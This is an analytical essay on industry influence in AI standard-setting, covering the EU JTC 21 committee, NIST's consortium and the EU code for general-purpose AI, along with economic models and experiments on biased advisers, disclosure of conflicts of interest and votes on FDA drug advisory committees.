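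The Commission had not cited any AI standard by February 2026. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They warn that industry involvement in standard-setting could dilute the Act's limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

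The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Its staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of detail (European Commission reply, February 2026). Two academics, Yeung and Shaw, want the Commission to handle politically contested standards itself through "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if JTC 21's work proved inadequate.

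### Rules on balance

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, forbids any single interest, company or person to dominate a committee. Its traditional test limits each interest category to a third of the members when the standard concerns safety, and to less than a majority otherwise. Under OMB Circular A-119, a White House instruction, federal agencies must, wherever practical, use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own. The bodies behind those standards should be open and balanced and offer appeals.

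These tests depend on how a body defines its categories. A safety committee would pass if it gave a third of its seats to labs, a third to banks and retailers that buy the labs' models, and a third to consultants, even though companies paid every member. ANSI also doesn't require a test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC rely mainly on national delegations. A company has no vote of its own and must persuade the other members of its country's committee. In 2022 the EU reinforced this principle by letting only national bodies make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. However, a multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has an office.

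### The Hydrolevel case

In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small rival, Hydrolevel, had begun to win customers with a design that had a time delay. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chair of the subcommittee that interpreted part of the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The subcommittee's chair, T.R. Hardin, worked for an insurance company. The two men helped prepare a letter asking the society whether the code allowed a delay. The society passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted a reply implying that devices with a delay were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

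Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the society was liable under antitrust law because its officers had appeared to act with its authority, even though it had never approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The ruling gives standards bodies a financial reason to watch their officers, though Congress reduced the possible damages in 2004. Limits on each interest's seats would not have prevented the scheme, because a manufacturer and an insurer normally count as different interests.

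Steel-conduit makers recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Court held that the makers could not claim immunity from antitrust law.

Both lawsuits came from a competitor that had lost sales. If engineers from every lab agreed to weaken a safety test, no lab would have a reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show that the weaker test had harmed them.

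### Counting JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others described as involved. It also examined three of the national "mirror" committees that decide how their countries vote.

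| Committee | People counted | From companies | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 38%, plus 17% from consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French mirror committee | Not given | Over half | 18% | 4% |
| British mirror committee | 89 | Over half | About 20% | 2% |
| Dutch mirror committee | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

The Commission put JTC 21's membership at more than 200, so the sample missed many people. If the true number were 200 and none of the missing 57 came from a company or consultancy, the combined share would fall from 55 to 39 percent. If all of them did, it would rise to 68 percent. The true share may be somewhat lower than 55 percent, because consultants need to attract clients and so have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect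 such a bias.

A newer official survey seems to contradict the count. In March 2025, a JTC 21 task group led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) sent members a questionnaire. The European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, but it gave no percentages or response rate. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

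Both counts could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. Without the 24 consultants, only 38 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample worked for companies. The disagreement may therefore be about whose interests consultants represent. Consultants do not have to name their clients publicly, and the Commission can't easily find out who those clients are, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

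Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy. It wanted JTC 21 to adopt rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban company staff, but it does not justify keeping their employers' names secret. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)).

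### Few members from frontier labs

Very few of the 54 company employees came from frontier labs. Corporate Europe Observatory identified at least one current Google employee and mentioned nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft had four current employees on the committee and Amazon had two. Both companies have invested heavily in labs and train their own models, but including them brings the total to only about seven, or 5 percent of the sample. IBM and Huawei had four each. More than half of the company employees represented European firms, in fields such as telecoms and medical devices.

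The labs have less reason to attend JTC 21 because its main standards cover high-risk uses of AI, while a separate code covers general-purpose models. The usual complaint about JTC 21 is therefore about large technology companies in general, and is little evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic staff do on such bodies.

Membership is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the process and at most five wrote the standards. If two of those five worked for Microsoft, the company would employ 40 percent of the writers, whatever its share of the membership.

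### What participants describe

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. One recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, as if they had reached consensus, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer group BEUC, saw a company's expert defend a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's head must present the position its members have agreed.

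These accounts are good evidence that companies sometimes coordinate across delegations, but not of how often, because the interviewees were not a random sample and many of those quoted worked for civil society groups or spoke anonymously. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, was less accusatory, but he too said that large corporations usually had more resources than non-profits and that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements.

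Other interests hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It and three groups representing consumers, workers and the environment receive EU money to take part, but none of the four has a vote.

### A Microsoft editor and the meaning of risk

Company staff have more prominent posts at SC 42. In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened working groups. JTC 21 considers international standards such as SC 42's for adoption in Europe, and more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the international standards, and six of the editors represented companies.

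One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and later became JTC 21's editor on the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for the AI Act's requirement to have a quality management system.

ISO defines risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a bank could count the profit it would lose by correcting a biased lending model as a risk, and weigh it against the harm to people unfairly refused loans. JTC 21's experts objected and agreed to go through the standard line by line. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for the duty. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

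Comparing the texts is informative here because the AI Act is an independent benchmark. The international standard would have weakened the European duty, and experts and officials prevented that. But the comparison does not show that Microsoft's editor caused the mismatch. ISO had used much the same definition of risk for many industries before SC 42 existed, and an editor from a university would probably have kept it.

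### NIST's consortium

More than 280 organisations belonged to NIST's consortium by June 2025. NIST had published the names of the founding members, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Since NIST's own staff write the guidance and members do not vote, the balance between company and other members matters less than at JTC 21, and the choice of topics matters more.

*Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes how that choice changed. At the consortium's first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro, who works for the research group Data & Society, asked NIST to address civil society's concerns, such as discrimination, in all the other groups too. NIST did not, and the proposed group became one on safety and security. Companies may have preferred this agenda, but so did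 officials concerned about national security, and Oduro does not report that any company asked for the change.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

Frontier labs had a much larger part in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Act let the Commission's AI Office invite model providers to help draw up the code and gave civil society and academics a supporting role. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, but only the providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs.

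The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process" (quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*). They accused companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI of having privileged access (Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*).

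However, independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, not company staff. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission required them to have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, much as it later did for its Scientific Panel. The labs could explain what was technically possible, but they had to persuade the chairs and vice-chairs to change the text.

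The chairs published three drafts before the final code of July 2025. In the drafts of November and December 2024, large-scale discrimination was one of the main systemic risks that companies had to assess. In the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final code lists four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must still look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

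This change reduced the labs' duties, but the chairs also had a legal reason for it. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and simple models can discriminate too. The labs had less success on outside testing. Google had publicly criticised compulsory third-party testing, but the final code requires independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code.

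Comparing drafts can therefore show who gained from a change, but not why the chairs made it. Records of the provider workshops would help, especially if they showed that a company proposed wording the chairs then adopted.

### How experts think companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and three co-authors looked beyond standards in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. They most often mentioned these channels:

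| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials to work on one risk before another |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying on a bill |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers who then avoid criticism |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding an unfavourable test result |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to admired engineers |
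| Media capture | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |

The frequencies reflect what these experts had in mind and don't measure how common or effective each practice is. Agenda-setting may come up more often because it is easy to observe, whereas outsiders seldom learn of a withheld test result. A committee seat would help with most of the six channels, but none requires one. For example, an engineer on SC 42 can propose a topic, present her company's data and earn the respect of officials in the same week.

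Tran and colleagues found that, in public comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These findings partly counter the fear that companies overwhelm officials with information.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. A lab could leave the detailed argument to its association, so the figures for businesses may understate what the industry supplies. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 percent of citations by commenters of their own work. Of the research that businesses cited, 16 percent was their own, compared with 40 percent for universities.

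The study cannot show whether any citation changed a rule, and standards committees hear much of their evidence in closed meetings.

### Who else would write the standards?

The best defence of company engineers is that they do work nobody else is funded to do. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described following the meetings and collecting her members' views as a full-time job. An employer such as Microsoft can easily pay for the travel and time, while a university lecturer may get little credit for the work. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) cite opportunity costs as one obstacle to broader participation and urge fellow academics to take part much more. JTC 21's standards are already late, and they would be delayed further if companies withdrew their engineers.

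This defence applies better to membership than to editing. A company engineer doesn't need to control the text to point out that a test is impossible, and the labs raised such points in the workshops on the EU code without controlling its text. Public money could pay for independent editors. The EU already gives the four groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects. If an experienced editor cost €150,000 a year, ten would cost €1.5 million, slightly less than Small Business Standards' share of that money.

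## What models and laboratory experiments say about advisers with a stake

Researchers can use mathematical models and experiments to separate the effect of an adviser's stake from that of expertise, which they can't do with the records of AI bodies. In a model, they can assume that an expert has perfect knowledge and vary only what the expert wants. In an experiment, they can pay some advisers to mislead and others to be accurate, then compare their advice.

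### The value of biased advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of an expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a different decision. Suppose an official has to decide how widely a company may release an AI model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (release to everyone). The right value depends on how safe the AI model is, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. An expert from the company knows the right value but wants her to choose one that is higher by b, his bias. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the value that person wants, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Both know b. The expert loses nothing by sending any particular message, and the official can't check what he tells her.

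The adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the official took his figures at face value, he would add b to each. She would expect this and subtract b, he would add more, and she could no longer learn anything from his figures. But he can still credibly name a broad category, such as "low" or "high", if the categories are wide enough that he gains nothing by naming the wrong one. The official then chooses the middle of the category.

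When the right value lies exactly on the border between two categories, the expert must be indifferent between reporting one and the other. The value he wants, which is b above the border, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints, which requires each category to be 4b wider than the one below it. With N categories, the extra widths add up to 2N(N−1)b, which must be less than 1, the length of the whole scale. The most informative advice uses the largest whole number N that meets this condition.

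*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the official's expected loss in this version of the model as 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is her expected loss with N equal categories, and the second is the extra loss because the categories are unequal. Without advice, she would choose 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083.

With a mild bias of 0.05, the expert can use three categories, with borders at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the official's expected loss is 0.016. With a bias of 0.2, he can use only two, with the border at 0.1, and her expected loss is 0.061. With a bias of 0.25 or more, he cannot tell her anything she should believe.

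The lowest category is always the narrowest, so an expert who favours release can give a precise warning but only vague reassurance. A safety institute learns much more when a lab employee says his company's model is very dangerous than when he says it is fine.

The official in this model is not fooled on average, because she knows the expert's bias and allows for it, but she gets less detailed information. Both she and the expert would be better off with more informative advice, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, part of a graduate course at MIT. The model also allows an outcome in which the official ignores the expert, who therefore has no reason to say anything useful. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

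*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which people passed on less information as their interests diverged, but often more than the theoretical model predicts. The paper also tests eight language models in the expert's role. In theory, advice from an expert with a bias of 0.12 carries at most 18 percent of the available information, but messages from the seven language models in the pooled results carried about 82 percent. These models usually stated the true value plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true value. A human expert who exaggerated as predictably would do little damage, as long as the official knew by how much.

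### Handing over the decision

The official could also let the expert decide. He would choose a value that is too high by b every time, and her loss would be b². *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that she does better this way than by asking for advice, as long as their conflict isn't too large relative to her uncertainty.

| Who decides | Official's loss, b = 0.05 | Official's loss, b = 0.2 |
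|---|---|---|
| Official, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Official, with the most informative advice | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| Expert | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Expert, up to a ceiling of 1−b | 0.0023 | 0.029 |

The official loses information by distrusting the expert. If she keeps the decision, he tells her only vague categories, even when his aims are close to hers. If she lets him decide, he uses everything he knows, and his decision is off by the same small amount each time. In this version of the model, she does better by handing over the decision than by listening to his advice whenever he can say anything credible. Handing it over is also better than deciding without him until b, the gap between their aims, reaches about 0.29.

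In the last row of the table, the official sets a ceiling in advance. The expert may choose any value up to 1−b, and the official's loss falls to b² − 4b³/3. A legislature does something similar when it caps a risk and lets a committee of engineers choose the figures below the cap.

A veto is different from a ceiling. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the official worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who fears rejection adjusts his proposals to get them accepted, so the official again loses some of his information. The European Commission has a veto over JTC 21's standards because it can refuse to cite them. In Dessein's model, that power is worth keeping only if the companies' engineers want something very different from what the Commission wants, and the dispute over the definition of risk suggests that they sometimes do.

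Later work found ways for the official to do better while keeping the decision. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that if she can limit how precisely the expert knows the facts, taking advice works better for her than handing the decision to a fully informed expert. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister receives the advice through a senior official whose bias is opposite to the expert's, which also works better than delegation for some levels of disagreement. A government could try this by having a civil servant who is sceptical of the labs summarise lab employees' advice.

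### Why AI oversight is different

Dessein's result might seem to justify letting lab employees write the rules, but it depends on assumptions that AI oversight rarely meets.

In the model, the official knows the size of the bias. In practice, a declaration of interests can show that a committee member owns $2 million of Anthropic stock, but not how much the stock affects her judgment. If the official hands over a decision because she thinks the bias is 0.05 when it is 0.3, she loses 0.09, which is more than if she had ignored the expert. The bias can also change. Jain and Roy give the example of a manager who wants to expand a factory more than headquarters does. A good sales forecast makes expansion more attractive to the manager, so headquarters should trust his account of local conditions less. A lab employee's advice on release rules could likewise become less reliable after a forecast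 of high revenue, even though he knows as much about safety as before.

The model counts only the official's loss, not harm to outsiders, and treats errors in either direction as equally bad. Suppose instead that the public suffers ten times as much when she allows too much as when she allows too little by the same amount. Letting the expert with a bias of 0.2 decide would then produce a loss of 0.4. If she ignored him and cautiously chose 0.24, the expected loss would be only about 0.19. With a bias of 0.05, delegating would produce a loss of 0.025 and still be much the better choice. Severe harm to outsiders therefore doesn't rule out delegation, but the expert's aims must be much closer to the public's.

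The company has no rivals either. A real standard also applies to a lab's competitors, so the lab may want a stricter rule than the public needs if it already meets that rule and its competitors don't. The same employee could argue for a looser rule in one clause and a stricter one in the next, and an official who knew only where the employee worked couldn't tell in which direction to correct the advice.

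Other departures from the model are more favourable to lab experts. The model has a single scale, but officials often compare options. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good he sells, so he can honestly say which is better. His advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, and the buyer gains too. A lab engineer who would like to drop two safety tests might still say truthfully which is less useful if both cost her company about the same. Officials may get better advice by asking experts to rank tests than by asking whether a test is needed.

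In the model, no one can check the expert's claims either, whereas a lab can hand over logs and test results. If an official knows that a result exists and the lab withholds it, she can reasonably assume that the result is bad.

### Two experts with opposite biases

*A model of expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, adds a second expert, who hears the first one's advice before speaking. In their model, the decision-maker never gains from consulting both experts if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, allowing a rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal everything they know.

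This is a better argument for a balanced committee than fairness alone. In the model, a second lab executive who also wants looser rules would add nothing, however brilliant, while someone who wants tighter rules would add a lot. Trump's science council, with 12 executives among its first 13 members, looks poorly designed by this standard, although the executives may disagree on matters that help one company and hurt another. For example, a Google employee could be a very useful critic of OpenAI's safety claims.

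But in Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts know the facts. A campaigner who has never seen a lab's test results can object to claims by the lab's employee but can't correct them. A committee with one lab engineer and one well-informed critic could therefore learn more from the engineer than a committee with one engineer and ten critics who haven't seen the evidence.

Wolitzky describes a harsher method, in which the decision-maker asks two experts separately and, if they disagree, does something both would hate. Neither expert then gains by lying if the other tells the truth. This method would be hard to use on AI, because two honest testers often get slightly different results and few ministers would ban a useful model because their advisers disagreed.

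### Why officials might not want the right answer

All of these models assume that the official wants to make the right decision. Theories of regulatory capture cast doubt on this assumption, and they differ on what officials want instead.

George Stigler's 1971 theory explains favourable regulation mainly through politics. Each firm in an industry can gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. Politicians need votes and money, so they give the industry what it asks for, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors or curbs on substitutes. His evidence included American states' truck weight limits in the 1930s, which were looser where farmers had more trucks. If Stigler is right, lab employees on a committee are mostly a sign of influence their companies already have, and removing them would change little. The Siemens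 case fits his theory, since the company had won its concession before its chair got an official role. The EU's code for general-purpose AI fits less well, because it requires some outside testing despite Google's opposition.

Ernesto Dal Bó, who reviewed the research in 2006, distinguished this broad idea of capture from a narrower one, in which a regulated firm manipulates the agency that regulates it. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the narrower kind. In their model, a legislature depends on an agency for facts about a firm, and the firm may reward the agency for hiding them. For example, a lab might offer a government tester a job if he leaves a dangerous capability out of his report. The legislature can reward the agency for reporting bad news, or give it less discretion so that the firm gains less from its silence.

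Regulators can side with an industry without any reward, through what the law professor James Kwak called "cultural capture". In 2014 he used the idea to help explain why American regulators had been lenient with banks before the financial crisis. He argued that officials side more readily with people they see as similar to themselves, people of higher status and people they know socially. The idea is plausible for AI safety institutes, which recruit from the labs and share their culture. It is hard to test, because an official who is persuaded by a good argument behaves much like one who is impressed by the person making it. If Kwak is right, conflict-of-interest rules are aimed at the wrong thing, because a tester who sells her shares still has the same friends.

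Hoping for a job in industry could make an official either lenient or keen to show her skill. She might even write complicated rules, which would make her knowledge more valuable to anyone who has to follow them.

Studies of government officials who later joined law firms have found both leniency and toughness. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the agency had, on the whole, enforced the rules more toughly.

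Part of the difference may come from what a future employer can see. When a tester breaks a model's safeguards and the report is published, any employer can read it, so publication rewards skill. If a tester quietly drops a finding, the lab concerned is likely to be the only employer that knows. By this reasoning, the US institute made leniency relatively more attractive to its staff when it stopped publishing its research.

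### Disclosure in the laboratory

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The hope is that people will discount advice from someone with a stake. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued that disclosure can make the advice worse by more than people discount it.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each an adviser or an estimator. Advisers closely examined six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when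 the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimate was too high, and only half of the estimators paired with these advisers learned about the conflict.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
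| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' answers grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. The increase in errors was significant, while the changes in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

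The table also shows a weakness in the experiment. With disclosure, the average answer was almost exactly right. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice pushed the average towards the truth, even though individual answers were further from it. Cain acknowledged the problem and ran a second study, in which 261 people took part and estimators priced four houses near the campus that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser and estimator stayed paired for all four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advice averaged about $204,000 when advisers earned more for accuracy, $236,137 with a hidden conflict and $255,394 with a disclosed one. The estimators discounted the advice significantly, which generally improved their answers.

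Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect recipients to discount what they say. They may also feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore call moral licensing. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found support for both explanations and again found that recipients discounted too little. Recipients did better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side.

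People can't easily ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the US population, after suggesting an answer 50 percent too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted a high answer, and others that it came from somebody who wanted a low one. The warnings made no significant difference. Cain also cites a mock trial in which the plaintiff's lawyer asked for damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, even though the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. A lab that supplies the first draft of a safety threshold could benefit in the same way, even if everyone involved knows who wrote it.

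### Later experiments and their limits

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain found in 2013 that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but were more likely to follow his advice. Rejecting the advice would have implied that he was dishonest, or denied him a benefit they now knew he wanted. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

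In the most encouraging experiment, reported by Sah and Loewenstein in 2014, advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Many of those who would have had to disclose a conflict chose not to have one, and their advice improved. This suggests that disclosure works best on people who can still sell their shares or turn down a consulting fee, and less well on a lab's current employees. Cain warns that advisers may also go out of their way to avoid meeting the technical conditions that require disclosure. US committee members who serve as representatives already fall outside those conditions.

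Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar design with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, and that it might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Members of an AI committee don't compete for clients in this way. A government may have only a few people to choose from, and a member who gives poor advice often keeps her seat until her term ends.

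Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments in which disclosure works well are often unrealistic, because they make it too clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. This is a fair point about lab employees, most of whom probably believe what they say. But the experiments with bad results are artificial too. The advisers are students with no career at stake, who earn a few dollars for misleading strangers they will never meet again.

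### Doctors and their patients

Susannah Rose, Sunita Sah and colleagues (2021) tested disclosure outside the laboratory, in a randomised trial with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Before an appointment, some patients received letters about their doctors' payments from industry. The letters increased patients' knowledge of the payments but had no significant effect on their trust in the doctors or on whether they kept the appointment. If patients respond so little, disclosure does little to protect them. It also does little harm to honest doctors, though such harm is a common objection to it. The trial didn't measure whether the doctors' advice changed, so it doesn't test the main finding of the coin-jar study.

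Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested how experts respond to disclosure. They sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the trials' quality and stated funding, and 269 replied. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Industry funding made them less willing whether the trial was rigorous or weak. Experts evidently take disclosures into account, while patients seem to ignore them, but experts may overcorrect. If scientists on an AI committee did the same, they could dismiss a sound test because a lab had paid for it.

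### From pairs to committees

Most members of an expert committee are more like Kesselheim's doctors than students guessing the value of a jar of coins. They know the subject, can ask for data and hear from several colleagues. Officials who can refuse an appointment and journalists who can embarrass a member also read their declarations, whereas the students' disclosures had no such readers. The bad results of the coin-jar study are therefore a weak reason to abolish declarations, though they are a good reason not to rely on them alone.

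The stakes are harder to compare. Advisers in the coin-jar study could earn at most $5.50 a round from an inflated estimate, while a lab researcher may own millions of dollars of stock. She also risks her reputation if colleagues catch her exaggerating, and no experiment has measured whether money or reputation matters more to lab researchers. Moral licensing is probably most dangerous among representative members, because the government has told them to speak for their company and everyone else expects them to.

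Committees could copy some of the conditions that helped in the experiments with little effort. A secretary can read out the declarations of interest instead of each member announcing their own. Members can write down their views on a threshold before they see a lab's draft, then compare that draft with one from somebody who has no stake. They can vote privately at first, which makes it easier to reject a respected colleague's advice. The committee would have to publish the votes afterwards for outsiders to check whether ties had affected them. American drug committees have published enough of their votes for researchers to do this.

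## How members with company ties vote on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether particular drugs are safe and effective enough to sell. Members vote in public, and the agency has disclosed many of their company ties, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted on the same drug at the same meeting.

### What the committees do

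A drug committee typically has 11 members, mostly doctors and medical researchers, who serve as special government employees. One member represents consumers, and a patient representative usually attends. The FDA can add voting consultants for a single meeting, such as a cardiologist when a diabetes drug may harm the heart. The company presents its trial results, FDA staff present their own analysis, and members of the public may speak. The committee then debates and votes, usually on the same day.

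Drug companies also have a representative on the committee who can speak but can't vote. A 1997 law requires this involvement, according to BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*. By contrast, the executives on President Trump's science and technology council are full members.

The FDA does not have to follow an advisory committee's vote, but it usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the agency acted in line with 88 percent of 298 votes from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved the drug after 142 of 147 votes in favour of a first approval (97 percent) and after 20 of 60 votes against (33 percent).

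The earlier *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) found more disagreement across all types of medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations 22 percent of the time, and it was stricter than they were in three-quarters of those cases. It disagreed no more often with committees whose members had conflicts of interest. If company ties had made the advice noticeably worse, FDA staff would probably have overruled those committees more often, so this is mild evidence that the ties did little harm.

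### The Vioxx and Bextra votes

Before 2007 the FDA granted waivers fairly freely. It automatically excluded members whose investments in an affected company exceeded $100,000 or 15 percent of their net worth, but it could permit smaller holdings. Under a January 2002 draft policy, which applied only to meetings about specific products, members were to disclose the type and approximate value of each tie, and whether it was with the drug's maker (the "sponsor") or a competitor.

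Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex were painkillers that many people took for arthritis. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and Pfizer's two drugs came under suspicion because they worked in a similar way. In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 advisers, including specialists in arthritis and in drug safety, whether the benefits of each drug justified selling it. The New York Times then found that ten of them had consulted for the drugs' makers.

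| Drug | Whole panel | Ten members with ties | Other 22 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31 for, 1 against | 10 for, 0 against | 21 for, 1 against |
| Bextra | 17 for, 13 against, 2 abstaining | 9 for, 1 against | 8 for, 12 against, 2 abstaining |
| Vioxx | 17 for, 15 against | 9 for, 1 against | 8 for, 14 against |

Without the ten members who had company ties, the panel would have opposed both Bextra and Vioxx. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) reports that, in total, 93 percent of the votes from members with ties favoured the drugs, against 56 percent of the other votes. If ten substitutes had replaced the members with ties and voted in the same proportions as the other members, Bextra would still have lost by about 18 to 12 and Vioxx by about 20 to 12.

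The gap in the votes is large, but money may not explain all of it. Companies that sell arthritis drugs tend to hire arthritis specialists, who treat patients that other painkillers haven't helped, while drug-safety experts spend their careers studying harm. If the ten members with company ties were mostly arthritis specialists, they might have voted much the same way without the fees.

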